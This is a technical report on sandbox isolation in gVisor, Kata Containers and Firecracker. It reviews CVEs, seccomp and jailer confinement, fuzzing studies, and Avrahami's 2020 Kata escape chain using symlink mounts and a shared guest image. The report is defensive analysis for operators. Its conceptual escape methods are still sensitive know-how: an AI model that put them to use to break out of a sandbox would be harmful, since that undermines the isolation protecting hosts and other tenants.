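# Documented escapes and isolation weaknesses in gVisor, Kata Containers and Firecracker

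## How the three sandboxes separate code from the host, and what counts as an escape

gVisor, Kata Containers and Firecracker are open-source systems for running code that nobody trusts on a machine that also does other work. Google developed gVisor. Amazon Web Services (AWS) released Firecracker in November 2018, and Kata Containers is a community project that puts ordinary containers inside virtual machines. Their main users are cloud companies that run many customers' programs side by side, and lately also companies whose AI agents write and run programs of their own. Firecracker was already carrying trillions of requests a month for AWS Lambda, a service that runs customers' functions on demand, according to Amazon Science's *How AWS’s Firecracker virtual machines work* (2020). Tan, Liu and Chen (2026), engineers at the Chinese company Tencent, report that they run millions of gVisor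 sandboxes a day to train AI agents.

The host is the machine the sandboxes run on. It may be a physical computer or a rented one, and it has its own Linux kernel. Tenants are the customers whose code shares that host. In ordinary containers, every tenant's code calls the host's kernel directly, and all three systems address this weakness.

### System calls and the shared kernel

A program cannot read a disk or send a network packet by itself. It has to make a request, known as a system call, to the kernel, the core of the operating system, which has full control of the machine. To read a file, a program makes one call to open it by name and another to copy its contents into the program's memory. *Containers and virtual machines* (2025), a set of MIT lecture notes, counts more than 350 system calls in Linux, and some of them, notably ioctl, give access to many specialised functions.

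An ordinary container, called a "namespace container" here, is a group of processes running on the host's own kernel, started by tools such as Docker and its lower-level component runc. Kernel features called namespaces limit what these processes can see, giving them their own file tree, process numbers and network addresses. Control groups, or cgroups, cap their use of memory and processor time. Many containers also have a seccomp filter, a list of permitted system calls that the kernel checks at every call.

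Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, compared five sandbox products on one server and queried the kernel version in each. The runc container returned the host's exact version string, while the gVisor sandbox and the three virtual-machine products each returned a different one.

Every permitted system call in a namespace container ends in the host kernel, and the namespaces are only records in that kernel's memory. If a bug in one of those calls lets a program overwrite kernel memory, the program can give itself root (full administrator rights) on the host, and the namespaces no longer restrict it. gVisor's *Security Model* gives the example of Dirty Cow, a bug in which a race between threads gave an ordinary program control over a page of memory that belonged to the system. Researchers find new Linux bugs of this general kind every year, according to the MIT notes, and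 people have repeatedly broken out of ordinary containers.

A stricter filter helps only up to a point, because a general-purpose container has to run general-purpose programs. Docker's default filter let 361 system calls through unconditionally when Andronchik and Lokhmakov checked it in May 2026. gVisor's introduction for security researchers describes a workload behind such filters as "only one system call away from host compromise". The threat model of containerd, a widely used program for managing containers, names the host kernel as the primary security boundary.

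### One file read, three designs

Each of the three systems puts another kernel between the sandboxed program and the host kernel. The designs differ widely in what happens when the program reads a configuration file.

In gVisor, the extra kernel is the Sentry, a process written in the memory-safe language Go that reimplements the Linux system calls. gVisor intercepts the program's system calls and the Sentry handles them, some without involving the host kernel. For example, when a program requests its own process ID, the Sentry looks it up in an internal table.

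gVisor gives the Sentry access to files stored on the host through the Gofer, a helper process that runs outside the sandbox. In the older mode, the Sentry forwards each request to open a file to the Gofer, which checks the request, opens the file and returns a file descriptor, a handle to the open file. The Sentry can then read the file directly through that handle, as Google Cloud describes. In 2023, the project made a faster mode, directfs, the default. The Gofer now passes the Sentry descriptors for the container's mounted directories, and the Sentry opens files under them itself.

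gVisor (2023) measured a 12% cut in running time on real workloads from this change. It had a price. The Sentry's seccomp filter now has to permit calls that open files, though it still forbids following symbolic links, and the Sentry holds file-access privileges that it previously did without. Operators who prefer the stricter arrangement can switch directfs off, according to gVisor's *Filesystem*. In both modes the program's own arguments never pass straight through to the host kernel, because the Sentry composes a fresh call.

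Kata Containers uses a full virtual machine. The system inside it, called the guest, has its own Linux kernel. KVM, part of the host's Linux kernel, runs the virtual machine using the processor's virtualization features. Guest code executes directly on the processor, but the processor translates every guest memory address through a second table that only the host can change, so the guest cannot address memory outside its allotment. When the guest does something that needs the host, the processor suspends it and returns control to KVM. A host process called the virtual machine monitor (VMM) sets up the machine and emulates its devices.

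Kata is a framework that can use several VMMs. Its documentation lists QEMU, Cloud Hypervisor, Firecracker and the project's own Dragonball, all of which use KVM. A flaw in QEMU therefore affects Kata users who chose QEMU. Each virtual machine holds one pod, the group of one or more containers that Kubernetes starts together. Inside the guest, the Kata agent starts the containers when it receives commands from the Kata runtime on the host.

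When a program in a Kata container reads the configuration file, its system call goes to the guest kernel, which returns the data from memory if it already has a copy. If it doesn't, and the container's files are in a host directory, the guest kernel writes a file request into a queue in memory that guest and host share. The queue follows virtio, the standard by which guests and VMMs exchange data, and the version for sharing directories is virtio-fs. A host process named virtiofsd reads the request, makes the matching system calls on the host and returns the answer. Kata Containers starts one virtiofsd for each virtual machine, though Dragonball has virtio-fs support built in. The host side has to handle directories, names and links for a guest that may be hostile. Kata can give a container a block device instead of a shared directory.

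Firecracker is a VMM for microVMs, small virtual machines with few emulated devices that start in a fraction of a second. It does not support virtio-fs, so it always uses a block device, which the guest sees as a plain virtual disk. To read the configuration file, the guest kernel uses its own file system to find which numbered blocks hold the contents, then queues a request for those blocks. The Firecracker process reads them from a backing file on the host and copies them into guest memory. File names and directories stay inside the guest. According to the MIT notes, this makes the block device the stronger boundary, because a disk offers little beyond reading and writing whole blocks, while a file system has renames, variable lengths, symbolic links and a great deal of state.

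AWS also cut down the rest of the VMM. In 2020, Firecracker had about 50,000 lines of Rust, another memory-safe language, while QEMU had more than 1.4 million lines of code. In *Firecracker* (2020), Agache, Brooker and colleagues write that the main gain for isolation comes from shifting the security-critical interface away from the operating system and towards hardware and "comparatively simpler software".

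Andronchik and Lokhmakov ran an echo command and a Python data-analysis script a hundred times each and recorded which system calls reached the host kernel. The Firecracker process used 13 distinct calls for both jobs. The Sentry used 33 for the first and 41 for the second, and the runc container used 57 and 62. A Firecracker guest relies mostly on its own kernel, so the host kernel receives the same few disk, network and timing operations whatever the program is doing.

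### The second layer

An attacker who exploits a bug in the Sentry or in a VMM gains control of one process on the host. gVisor is designed with this possibility in mind. What the attacker can do next depends on how tightly the host confines that process, and all three systems confine it with the same Linux features that ordinary containers use. These features work better here than in ordinary containers because a filter for the Sentry or Firecracker only has to suit one known program with modest needs, while a container's filter has to suit anything a customer might run.

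A seccomp filter stops the Sentry from starting new programs or opening outbound connections on the host, among other things. The Sentry also runs in its own user namespace, with few privileges, and in a mount namespace that contains no files.

Firecracker uses a separate program, the jailer, to confine the VMM. The jailer starts with root privileges, builds a new root directory for the VMM, moves into it, and creates the two device files that the VMM needs for KVM and networking. It can also place the VMM in separate network and process namespaces. It then drops its root privileges and starts the VMM, according to Firecracker's jailer documentation. From then on, the VMM can access only what someone has deliberately made available to it. The Firecracker process loads its seccomp filter immediately before guest code begins to run, according to *Study of Firecracker MicroVM* (Jain, 2020).

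Kata's second layer depends on the configuration. Cloud Hypervisor applies a seccomp filter to each of its threads. virtiofsd also has a sandbox and a seccomp filter, but Vulners' *Kata guest escape* describes a Kata setup that ran it as root with both turned off. Kata also isolates each container with namespaces inside the guest, so an attacker who starts without special privileges will often have to compromise the guest kernel before attacking the VMM.

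Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that in May 2026 the default filters permitted 55 system calls for Firecracker and 84 for the Sentry. The MIT notes give 36 for Firecracker and between 53 and 68 for the Sentry, citing *Blending Containers and Virtual Machines*, a comparison published in 2020. Either the lists have grown or the two teams counted differently. These counts show how much of the host kernel an attacker could still reach from a compromised process, but not how many bugs that part of the kernel contains.

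A full escape from gVisor usually takes one bug to gain control of the Sentry and another in the host kernel that can be reached through the system calls the filter still allows. The Sentry and the Linux kernel share no code, so the same mistake is unlikely to be in both. For Firecracker, an attacker normally needs a bug in the VMM and then a way past the jailer and the filter. However, KVM is part of the host kernel, and a bug there can let a guest reach the host without going through the VMM. Some operators also leave out the second layer. The gVisor developers observe that the user-space support code for virtual machines often runs without a sandbox, in which case an attacker who controls the VMM can access everything its host account can.

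### A scale of outcomes

Security writers use "escape" loosely. For all three systems, this report defines an escape as code inside a sandbox gaining code execution, or access to files or memory, on the host or in another tenant's sandbox. A flaw with a lesser effect is an isolation weakness. The table orders the outcomes roughly by severity and gives the nearest classes in gVisor's *Security and Vulnerability Reporting*, the most detailed scale that any of the three projects publishes.

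| Outcome | What the attacker gains | Nearest gVisor class | Escape? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | Power to stop a sandbox or the host | SelfDoS, PeerDoS, HostDoS | No |
| More rights inside the sandbox | Root in the container, or files reserved for root | InternalEsc, InternalRead | No |
| Guest root | Full administrator rights inside the virtual machine | None, since gVisor has no separate guest system | No |
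| Control of the VMM or Sentry | Own code in a confined host process | None | Not while the second layer holds |
| Host code execution or file access | Own code, or reading and writing files, on the host | Escape, HostLeak, Exfil | Yes |
| Access to another tenant | Own code or data access in a neighbour's sandbox | Lateral | Yes |

The gVisor developers use the label Escape only for running arbitrary code on the host, and they label reading host files HostLeak. They consider taking control of the Sentry a notable bug but not an escape. They rank crashes by what is affected, with crashing the host or a neighbour's sandbox above becoming root in one's own sandbox, and crashing only one's own sandbox near the bottom.

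Their scheme pairs each outcome with the attacker's starting position, which ranges from only being able to send network traffic to the sandbox to already having root on the host. For example, the developers treat reading host files through the sandbox as a vulnerability if the attacker controls only the code inside it, but as intended behaviour if the attacker is allowed to choose which host directories it mounts.

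Operators define an escape in similar ways. Vercel (2026), a hosting company that runs customers' code in containers inside Firecracker microVMs, offered researchers up to $1 million in total over two weeks in August 2026. It assumed that the attacker already had guest root, and it paid nothing for breaking out of the container into the guest. The top reward, $50,000, was for reading or changing another tenant's data. Vercel also accepted attacks that bypassed its network firewall without leaving the microVM. These are closest to gVisor's Exfil class.

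Published flaws usually carry a CVE number and a CVSS score. The CVE number identifies one publicly listed flaw but doesn't indicate how serious it is or whether anyone has exploited it. The CVSS score rates severity from 0 to 10 using fixed criteria for the access an attacker needs, the difficulty of the attack and the possible damage, but it doesn't account for how many installations are exposed. Mondoo's *CVE 2020 2026*, for instance, lists a Kata flaw at 7.8, a score that reflects both high possible damage and a difficult attack. vuln.today's *Kata Containers CVE-2026-44210* labels another Kata flaw "medium", although the flaw lets anyone who can create pods read or write any file on the host.

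Counting CVE numbers is even riskier. The gVisor project generally assigns one only if the flaw crosses the sandbox boundary, does not depend on the attacker controlling the configuration, and is specific to gVisor. A flaw that lets an attacker take over the Sentry but go no further might therefore never receive a number. Andronchik and Lokhmakov left libkrun, a VMM with no published CVEs, out of their ranking because they judged that nobody had examined it closely enough for the zero to be meaningful.

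## gVisor: bugs in the Sentry and in its path to the host

An attacker inside gVisor can target the Sentry itself or its few channels to the host. Andronchik and Lokhmakov counted seven gVisor flaws with CVE numbers as of 20 May 2026. Three date from 2018, and gVisor's developers fixed the other four between October 2023 and March 2024.

| Flaw | Part at fault | What the attacker starts with | Effect | Fixed |
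|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2018-20168 | Page tables | A program in the sandbox | Crash | August 2018 |
| CVE-2018-16359 | The Sentry's seccomp filter | Control of the Sentry | Renaming files on the host | August 2018 |
| CVE-2018-19333 | Shared memory | An unprivileged program in the sandbox | Reading and changing other programs' memory in the same sandbox | By November 2018 |
| CVE-2024-10026 | Network stack | Network contact with the sandbox | Learning its local address and a boot identifier | October 2023 |
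| CVE-2024-10603 | Network stack | Network contact with the sandbox | Predicting port numbers | November 2023 |
| CVE-2023-7258 | Mount tracking | Root in the sandbox and permission to mount | Crash of the sandbox | December 2023 |
| CVE-2025-2713 | runsc's handling of file permissions | An unprivileged account | Access to restricted files | March 2024 |

CVE-2018-16359 is the only one of these bugs that clearly gives access to host files, and an attacker could use it only after taking over the Sentry by some other means.

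### Memory that the Sentry lost track of

Linux lets programs share a region of memory. One program creates the region, others attach it to their own address spaces, and a program can later ask the kernel to remove it. In gVisor, the Sentry does the kernel's part. It keeps a count of the remaining uses of the memory, called a reference count, and when the count reaches zero it gives the memory to the next program that needs some.

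In 2018, Max Justicz found an error in this count and described it on justi.cz. The Sentry lowered the count each time a program asked to remove a region, even if an earlier request had already lowered it. The count could therefore reach zero while a program still had the region attached. The Sentry then gave the same memory to another program, and the first program could read and change whatever the second kept there.

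The attacker needed only an unprivileged program in the sandbox, and the victim could be a program running as root. Justicz's demonstration changed the memory of an unrelated Python process, and the Sentry crashed at the end because the count had fallen below zero. *Discussing Exploitation and Priv Escalation* (2018), an analysis from the rival sandbox project Nabla Containers, assumes the attacker has already taken over a database or web server. It describes the gain as a limited ability to write to certain memory that gVisor can access.

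Justicz later added a note to the post saying that the flaw is not a sandbox escape. Root inside gVisor is a status that the Sentry records, and it gives no rights on the host. An attacker could steal keys or passwords from another program in the same sandbox, or take over that program, but would still have to compromise the Sentry and then escape its confinement to reach the host.

The severity scores for this flaw are a poor guide because they would put it at the top of a ranking of gVisor's flaws, even though it is contained. stack.watch's *Google Gvisor* lists it at 9.8 out of 10. releasealert.dev lists it at 7.5, above the 7.1 it gives CVE-2018-16359, which does reach host files. Under gVisor's present policy, the contained flaw would not normally get a CVE number.

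CVE-2023-7258 involved a similar bookkeeping error. The Sentry counts the references to each mount, which is a file system attached at a directory. According to OSV's *CVE-2023-7258* (2024), an error in this counting could make the Sentry panic, Go's term for a program stopping itself when it detects an impossible state. Because the Sentry is the sandbox's kernel, every program in the sandbox stops too.

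The attacker needed root in the sandbox and permission to mount volumes. Anyone with those rights can usually stop the sandbox's programs anyway, which helps explain the modest score of 4.8. The bug was in releases from October 2022 to November 2023.

The oldest crash on the list, CVE-2018-20168, comes from how gVisor handled page tables. Processors translate a program's memory addresses by walking through several levels of these tables, and they cache parts of the result. According to stack.watch, gVisor reused a table at a different level without clearing that cache. The processor could then combine old and new entries into a nonexistent physical address, and a crafted program could use this to cause a panic.

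### Predictable numbers in the network stack

gVisor does not use the host's network stack in its normal configuration. The Sentry has its own, written in Go, and the host only carries the packets in and out. A network stack constantly has to choose numbers that outsiders should not be able to guess. For example, every outgoing TCP connection gets a source port, and an outsider who can predict the port has an easier time forging packets for that connection.

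gVisor chose some of these numbers badly. In CVE-2024-10026, a weak hash function and short secret seeds let an outsider work out the sandbox's local network address and an identifier that stays the same until the next restart. This is enough to recognise the same sandbox again across different connections. CVE-2024-10603 concerns the choice of port numbers. Andronchik and Lokhmakov trace both flaws to math/rand, Go's ordinary random number generator, which is fast but was never meant for secrets. The developers replaced it with a cryptographically secure generator.

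Inon Kaplan, Ron Even and Amit Klein, of the Hebrew University and Bar-Ilan University, are credited with CVE-2024-10026. They are the only outside academics credited with a flaw in any of the five sandbox engines that Andronchik and Lokhmakov compared, for the two-year period the comparison covers. The developers were still working on the repair in April 2026, when they changed five more pieces of code that used the old generator. Andronchik and Lokhmakov advise operators to watch for further CVEs of this type.

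They class both flaws as HostLeak, gVisor's label for reading host data. This seems too strong, since neither flaw exposes host files or memory. By this report's definitions, both are isolation weaknesses.

gVisor also leaks some information about the host that no CVE covers. Andronchik and Lokhmakov ran 28 checks for details that identify the host. Two succeeded in gVisor, where a program could read the host's total memory and the product name stored in its BIOS, the built-in software that starts the machine. On rented machines, the product name often reveals the cloud provider. With the same checks, they found ten leaks in the runc container and none in the Firecracker product. The gVisor leaks come from two files that the Sentry does not yet replace with invented contents, so they look easy to fix.

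### What Go prevents, and what is left

Many of the worst bugs in Linux are memory errors in C. A C program that writes past the end of an array overwrites whatever comes next in memory, and an attacker who controls the data being written can often take over the program. Go checks every array access against the array's length and panics if the access is out of bounds. It also frees an object only when nothing refers to it. In ordinary Go code, a mistake that would let an attacker take over a C program usually causes a crash instead.

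gVisor's *Containing a Real Vulnerability* (2020) relies partly on this argument in discussing CVE-2020-14386, a memory-corruption bug in Linux's packet sockets.

These guarantees cover Go's own objects, but not the memory that the Sentry gives to sandboxed programs, which it has to track with its own reference counts. Justicz's bug was an error in the Sentry's logic for counting those references. The result was "basically a use-after-free", a classic C error, even though the Sentry is written in a memory-safe language and its code broke none of Go's rules.

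Races between threads can defeat Go's bounds checks. Go stores a reference to an array as several separate values, including an address and a length. If one thread reads them while another is changing them, it may get the old address with the new length, and the bounds check then allows an access to the wrong memory. A kernel also needs to handle raw addresses, for page tables and for copying data in and out of programs. Go provides the "unsafe" package for this, but the programmer has to get the checks right, as in C.

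The best published evidence on the bugs that remain in practice comes from fuzzing, which means feeding a program many generated inputs and watching for failures. For a kernel, the inputs are sequences of system calls. *G-Fuzz* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a fuzzer that targets a chosen line of gVisor's code. This helps a company that maintains its own version of gVisor check whether a newly published bug affects it, or whether a patch works.

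G-Fuzz first finds which parts of the Sentry can lead to the chosen line and how many steps away each one is. For six sample targets, this took 97 seconds on average, compared with almost 19 hours for an earlier method. It then infers which system calls are likely to matter, so it doesn't have to try all of the more than 200 that gVisor supports. While running, it alternates between inputs that get closer to the target and inputs that reach any new code, and it switches when one approach has made no progress for several minutes.

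Li and colleagues chose 130 targets: 50 random places in the code, 50 places that patches had changed, and 30 known bugs. They compared G-Fuzz with Syzkaller, the standard fuzzer for kernels, and with a version of Syzkaller with an older aiming method added. Each fuzzer had 20 attempts at each target, and each attempt lasted 24 hours for the places in the code and 72 hours for the bugs. Of the 130 targets, 59 were reached by at least one fuzzer, and G-Fuzz did better than Syzkaller on 58 of those. In the most extreme case, G-Fuzz took 9 minutes on average to reach the target, while Syzkaller took more than 19 hours.

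No fuzzer reached 71 of the targets, including 19 of the 30 known bugs. The team had already confirmed that these bugs were real by running existing test programs. A fuzzer can evidently miss a bug in gVisor even after running for days with the bug's location given to it in advance.

The team then ran G-Fuzz on gVisor-x, a modified version that the Chinese company Ant Group uses widely, and found seven new flaws, which Ant Group's developers confirmed. Li and colleagues describe two as buffer overflows, two as concurrency bugs, and one each as a stack overflow, a logic error and a floating-point error. All seven showed up as a panic or a fatal error. In both buffer overflows, Go's bounds check caught the invalid access and reported that an index was out of range.

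One of the concurrency bugs was another reference-counting mistake, in the Sentry's records of files it gets through the Gofer. The other is more worrying because its error message came from Go's own memory allocator. The allocator's records had become inconsistent, which correct Go code should not be able to cause.

According to Li and colleagues, a malicious program could use such flaws to crash gVisor and stop the service running in it, and a race might let an attacker gain privileges. They did not demonstrate a privilege gain or an escape. Some of the seven flaws may lie in code that Ant Group added, so they are weak evidence of how many bugs the official version has. They fit the pattern of the CVE list, where crashes and counting errors are common and nobody has shown an attacker running their own code inside the Sentry.

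Google's developers also run Syzkaller against gVisor continuously and publish the results. Of the five engines that Andronchik and Lokhmakov compared, only gVisor is publicly fuzzed in this way. But they found no sign in the code history that a fuzzer had discovered any of the three gVisor flaws from the two years they studied. All three involve permissions or predictable numbers, which don't cause crashes that a fuzzer could detect.

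### The calls the Sentry may make

If an attacker takes over the Sentry, the host kernel still checks each of its system calls against a seccomp filter. *Optimizing seccomp usage in gVisor* (Perot, 2024) describes how gVisor builds this filter each time a sandbox starts. gVisor first makes a list of permitted calls, each with conditions on its arguments, based on settings such as the method for intercepting system calls and any optional features in use. It then translates the list into a program of at most 4,096 instructions and loads the program into the host kernel, which runs it each time the Sentry makes a system call.

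The Sentry uses most of the permitted calls to manage memory, coordinate threads, keep time, and move data through files and connections that are already open. Futex, which threads use to wait for each other, is by far the most frequent. Some features, including direct use of the host's network, performance profiling and access to graphics processors, require a looser filter than the default, which permits 84 calls. Enabling these features exposes more of the host kernel to attack from a compromised Sentry.

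Andronchik and Lokhmakov also tested whether a program inside each sandbox could reach 14 kernel features that attackers have used, each linked to a family of known CVEs. Five were reachable in gVisor, seven in the Firecracker product and 11 in the runc container. For several of the others, including io_uring, a fast interface for input and output with a long record of bugs, the Sentry returns an error indicating that the call does not exist. They point out that a reachable feature is not necessarily exploitable, and the count does not measure bugs in the features that remain.

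Their test also revealed two limits in the confinement around the Sentry. In a default Docker installation, user ID 0 in the Sentry's process mapped to user ID 0 on the host, which is the root account. An attacker who got past the filter would therefore act as root, but with reduced privileges. runsc also silently discards any profile for AppArmor, a Linux feature that restricts which files and operations a program may use. An operator who asks Docker for such a profile may wrongly believe it is in force.

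Perot's team timed a software build with the normal filter and with one that approved everything, and found that the filter's checks took about 3.6% of the total running time. They shortened the filter program to less than a quarter of its earlier length without dropping any checks.

### The filter that allowed renaming

In August 2018, Jann Horn of Project Zero, Google's team for finding unknown flaws in widely used software, examined what a compromised Sentry could do. Horn (2018) reported in *gVisor Sentry Invalid Access Vulnerability* that the filter permitted renameat, the call that renames or moves a file. This alone might have been harmless if the Sentry had been confined to its own directory, but it could see the host's real file tree.

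A more selective seccomp filter cannot fix this. The filter receives only the system call's number and up to six numeric arguments, and the argument for a file name is just the memory address where the name is stored. The filter can therefore allow or forbid renaming altogether, but it cannot allow it only for certain files. Protecting specific files is the role of the file-system confinement, which was missing.

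Horn confirmed the problem by using a debugger on the host to make the Sentry issue the call, which renamed a file in the host's root directory. Moving files can be enough to compromise a machine because many host programs trust whatever file is at a particular path.

Horn found further gaps in the filter that existed only when the operator enabled host networking, an option that already carried a warning in gVisor's documentation. The filter then also allowed connect and ioctl without restricting their arguments, so a compromised Sentry could have contacted the host's service manager.

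OSV's *CVE-2018-16359* (2018) dates the fix to 23 August 2018. Andronchik and Lokhmakov describe the flaw as the only escape in gVisor's history. Its effect does reach the host, but Horn began with control of the Sentry, which a real attacker would have had to gain through another bug. Horn had found a flaw in the second layer when nobody had published a way through the first, so it falls short of an escape as defined here.

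The host's file tree is no longer visible to the Sentry. Li's 2023 conference talk *gVisor* lists the same kinds of confinement for the Gofer.

### From the Gofer to directfs

The renaming flaw departed from gVisor's design, in which the Gofer opened and moved host files. The Sentry and the Gofer communicated through 9P, a protocol for requesting files over a connection. An attacker who controlled the Sentry would have needed a second bug, either in the Gofer or in the host kernel, to reach a file outside the container's directories.

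Directfs, the faster mode that is now the default, gives up part of this protection by letting the Sentry open files itself. An attacker gains little from this for files inside the container's directories, because the sandbox was always allowed to use them. The greater risk is that a compromised Sentry can now make file-system calls directly to the host kernel, whose file-system code is large and has had many bugs.

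Keeping the Sentry within its directories therefore depends on rules that the host kernel enforces, such as the ban on following symbolic links and the mount namespace that contains no files. The renaming flaw shows that the namespace is important because a filter that permits file calls can't limit which files the process reaches.

None of the seven CVEs concerns directfs. This is only partly reassuring, because a flaw in directfs would mostly help an attacker who had already broken the Sentry, and the public record contains no such attackers. Operators who run hostile code and read few files have a reasonable case for using the older mode, but the slowdown may be hard to accept for those whose programs open thousands of small files.

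### A permission flaw in runsc

CVE-2025-2713 is a flaw in runsc, the program that creates and starts a sandbox. *CVE-2025-2713* (2025), published by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, describes a process that ran with near-root permissions until its first fork. Until then, an unprivileged user could access restricted files. INCIBE lists scores of 6.8 and 7.8 under two versions of CVSS. MITRE's *CVE-2025-2713* (2025) credits Alex Ridevski with the discovery.

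It is less clear where the attacker starts. The official description, local privilege escalation in runsc, suggests someone with an ordinary account on the host, where runsc runs. Such an attacker would already be outside the sandbox. Andronchik and Lokhmakov instead classify the flaw as InternalEsc, a gain in rights inside the sandbox. The title of the fix, "Apply image's file capabilities", supports their classification because it refers to permissions attached to files in a container's image. On either reading, the flaw gives sandboxed code no way to reach the host.

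Sources also disagree about which versions are affected. MITRE's record marks the release of 19 March 2025 as unaffected, which could lead an operator to think that all earlier releases are vulnerable. INCIBE puts the boundary a year earlier, at release 20240325.0. The earlier date is almost certainly right, because Andronchik and Lokhmakov found the fix in that release and Debian's *CVE-2025-2713* lists a package built from July 2024 code as fixed.

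This delay is typical of gVisor. For the four most recent CVEs, the fix appeared in a public release between 165 and 458 days before the CVE did. Operators who update only when a CVE appears were therefore exposed for months after the fixes became public, while those who install each new release as it comes out were already protected. Debian still lists the gVisor package in its "bookworm" release, built from December 2022 code, as vulnerable to CVE-2025-2713.

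### No published full escape

No public report describes a full escape from gVisor, in which sandboxed code takes over the Sentry and then runs its own code on the host. Andronchik and Lokhmakov counted three gVisor CVEs in the two years to May 2026, none of them escapes, and four runc CVEs in the same period, all of them escapes. Their study did not include live attacks with unpublished bugs, so it shows what others had reported, not how well gVisor would withstand a determined team.

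Bounty programmes come closer to such a trial. In Lupin & Holmes' *We hacked Google’s A.I Gemini and leaked its source code* (2025), security researchers describe running code in the gVisor sandbox behind Google's Gemini chatbot. They knew of nobody who had escaped from it, and they mention a $100,000 reward for doing so. They wanted a different kind of challenge, and extracted part of Gemini's source code without leaving the sandbox. Google had put files there that it did not mean to publish, so stronger isolation would not have prevented the leak.

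Google (2021) gave Bastien Chatelard $31,337 for a report named "Escaping GKE gVisor sandboxing using metadata". GKE, Google's managed Kubernetes service, offers gVisor as an option. Chatelard found that a mistake in GKE's network rules let sandboxed programs reach the metadata API, an internal service that gives a rented machine information about itself and can also issue credentials. Despite the report's title, the finding involved no flaw in gVisor's own code. It was still serious for GKE's customers, because a stolen credential could be more useful to an attacker than code execution on one host.

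The lack of a published escape is some evidence that gVisor is hard to escape, given the size of the reward and the number of companies that depend on gVisor. The evidence would be stronger if gVisor's policy guaranteed a CVE number for every takeover of the Sentry.

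## Kata Containers: the agent in the guest and the runtime that trusts it

Unlike gVisor, Kata Containers has a published full escape. In *Escaping Virtualized Containers* (2020), Yuval Avrahami, a researcher at Palo Alto Networks, started from an ordinary container and ended up running code on the host. Avrahami presented the attack at the Black Hat USA security conference on 6 August 2020 (InfoconDB, 2020). It went through Kata's agent in the guest and its runtime on the host, and needed no bug in KVM or the guest kernel.

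### What the runtime asks of the agent

The Kata runtime sends requests to the agent, which has root in the guest and runs a small ttRPC server to receive them. ttRPC is a protocol in which one program calls a named function in another, with given arguments. Kata Containers describes two channels for these requests: VSOCK, a type of socket that connects a virtual machine to its host, and an emulated serial port.

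For a new pod, the runtime first sends a CreateSandbox request. It then sends a CreateContainer request for each container, specifying the command to run, the environment variables, the restrictions to apply and the storage to mount. ExecProcess starts another process in a running container, for example when an administrator opens a shell. CopyFile places a file in the guest. Other requests set up the guest's network or add swap space.

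In ordinary use, Kata Containers trusts the host but not the guest. According to its published threat model, the aim is to protect the host's infrastructure from users and workloads that may be malicious. The agent can therefore obey the runtime, but the runtime should not rely on anything the guest controls, including the agent's replies, which the runtime has to parse, and the directory that host and guest share. The runtime delivers the container's files through that directory, and the guest has as much control over its contents as the host does. Avrahami listed the agent's replies, the shared directory and the VMM as ways to attack the host.

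### The 2020 chain

Avrahami reported four flaws. Three of them together let an attacker in a container run code on the host, and the fourth could disable the host.

| Flaw | Missing safeguard | What the attacker needs | Effect | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2020-2023 | Limits on which guest devices a container may open | A container with the right to create device files | Guest root | Releases 1.10.5 and 1.11.1 |
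| CVE-2020-2025 | Protection of the guest image from changes | Write access to the guest's disk under Cloud Hypervisor | Control of guests that start later | By August 2020 |
| CVE-2020-2026 | A check for symbolic links before mounting | Control of the guest before the runtime creates a container | Possible code execution on the host | Releases 1.10.5 and 1.11.1 |
| CVE-2020-2024 | A check for symbolic links before unmounting | Guest root | Unusable host | Release 1.11.0 |

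**The guest's disk.** Docker or Kubernetes gives the Kata runtime a configuration meant for a namespace container. The runtime has to adapt it because the guest's hardware differs from the host's, and in doing so it dropped several cgroup settings. Most of these only limit resource use, and a container that exhausts its own guest's resources mainly affects itself.

The device cgroup controls which devices a container may open. Without it, a container could open the guest's root disk and change its contents, including the agent and the guest's other system programs.

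The container needed CAP_MKNOD, the Linux permission to create device files. Docker granted it by default, and so did Kubernetes with containerd, but not with CRI-O, another container manager. According to GCVE's *CVE-2020-2023* (2020), the flaw affected QEMU and Cloud Hypervisor guests in their default configuration. It did not affect guests that load their whole system into memory at startup.

Changing the disk was not enough, because a kernel keeps running programs in memory and may not read them from disk again. Avrahami worked around this and gained guest root. The maintainers patched both the runtime and the agent.

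By default, Kata starts every guest from the same disk image file on the host. Changes made by one guest should disappear when it stops, but Avrahami discovered by accident that under Cloud Hypervisor they persisted in the shared file. After a test of the disk attack, Kata stopped working, and the image file contained the test's garbage data.

An attacker could therefore plant a modified agent in every guest that later started on the same host, including other customers' guests. QEMU and Firecracker used the same image by default, so their users were also exposed if a neighbour used Cloud Hypervisor. This already counts as an escape under this report's definition, because the attacker's code ends up in other tenants' sandboxes. The maintainers fixed the flaw, and Cloud Hypervisor can now discard a guest's changes to the image.

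Before a container starts, the runtime places its files in the shared directory with a bind mount, which makes an existing directory accessible at a second location. It removes the mount after the container stops. Both operations followed symbolic links, which redirect one path to another. A hostile guest could therefore put a link at the path the runtime was about to use, and the runtime would mount the files at the link's target on the host or unmount whatever was mounted there.

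CVE-2020-2026 let the attacker mount their container's filesystem over a host directory. A host program that looked for its files in that directory could then run the attacker's code.

The attacker had to control the guest before the runtime created the container. This is normally impossible in a guest with only one container, because the attacker's code is not there yet. The modified image made it possible, since the attacker controlled the next guest to start from it as soon as that guest booted. GCVE's *CVE-2020-2026* (2020) describes a second way, which requires a guest that runs several containers. In a Kubernetes pod, an attacker who had taken over the guest from one container could wait for the runtime to create another, without needing the image flaw. Avrahami demonstrated only the single-container case, under Docker, and noted that exploitation is more complicated under Kubernetes.

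The VMM's seccomp filter did not protect against this attack because the runtime did the mounting, which requires root on the host.

An attacker needed only root in the guest to exploit CVE-2020-2024. According to Kata Containers (2020), the runtime's unmount operation also detached everything mounted beneath the target. If the target was the host's root directory, the host lost system directories that most programs depend on, such as /proc and /sys, and could no longer run containers. Kubernetes normally restarts containers that die, so a guest could trigger the operation repeatedly. This flaw is an isolation weakness rather than an escape because the attacker gains no code execution or file access.

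GCVE's *CVE-2020-2024* (2020) classifies the cause of the unmounting flaw as improper link resolution, the same class as the mounting flaw. Release 1.11.0 fixed only the unmounting flaw, and release 1.11.1 fixed the mounting flaw.

None of the four flaws involved memory corruption, so a memory-safe language would not have prevented them. The full chain depended on Cloud Hypervisor, one of three VMMs Kata then supported, and Avrahami described it as "not an indictment against Kata".

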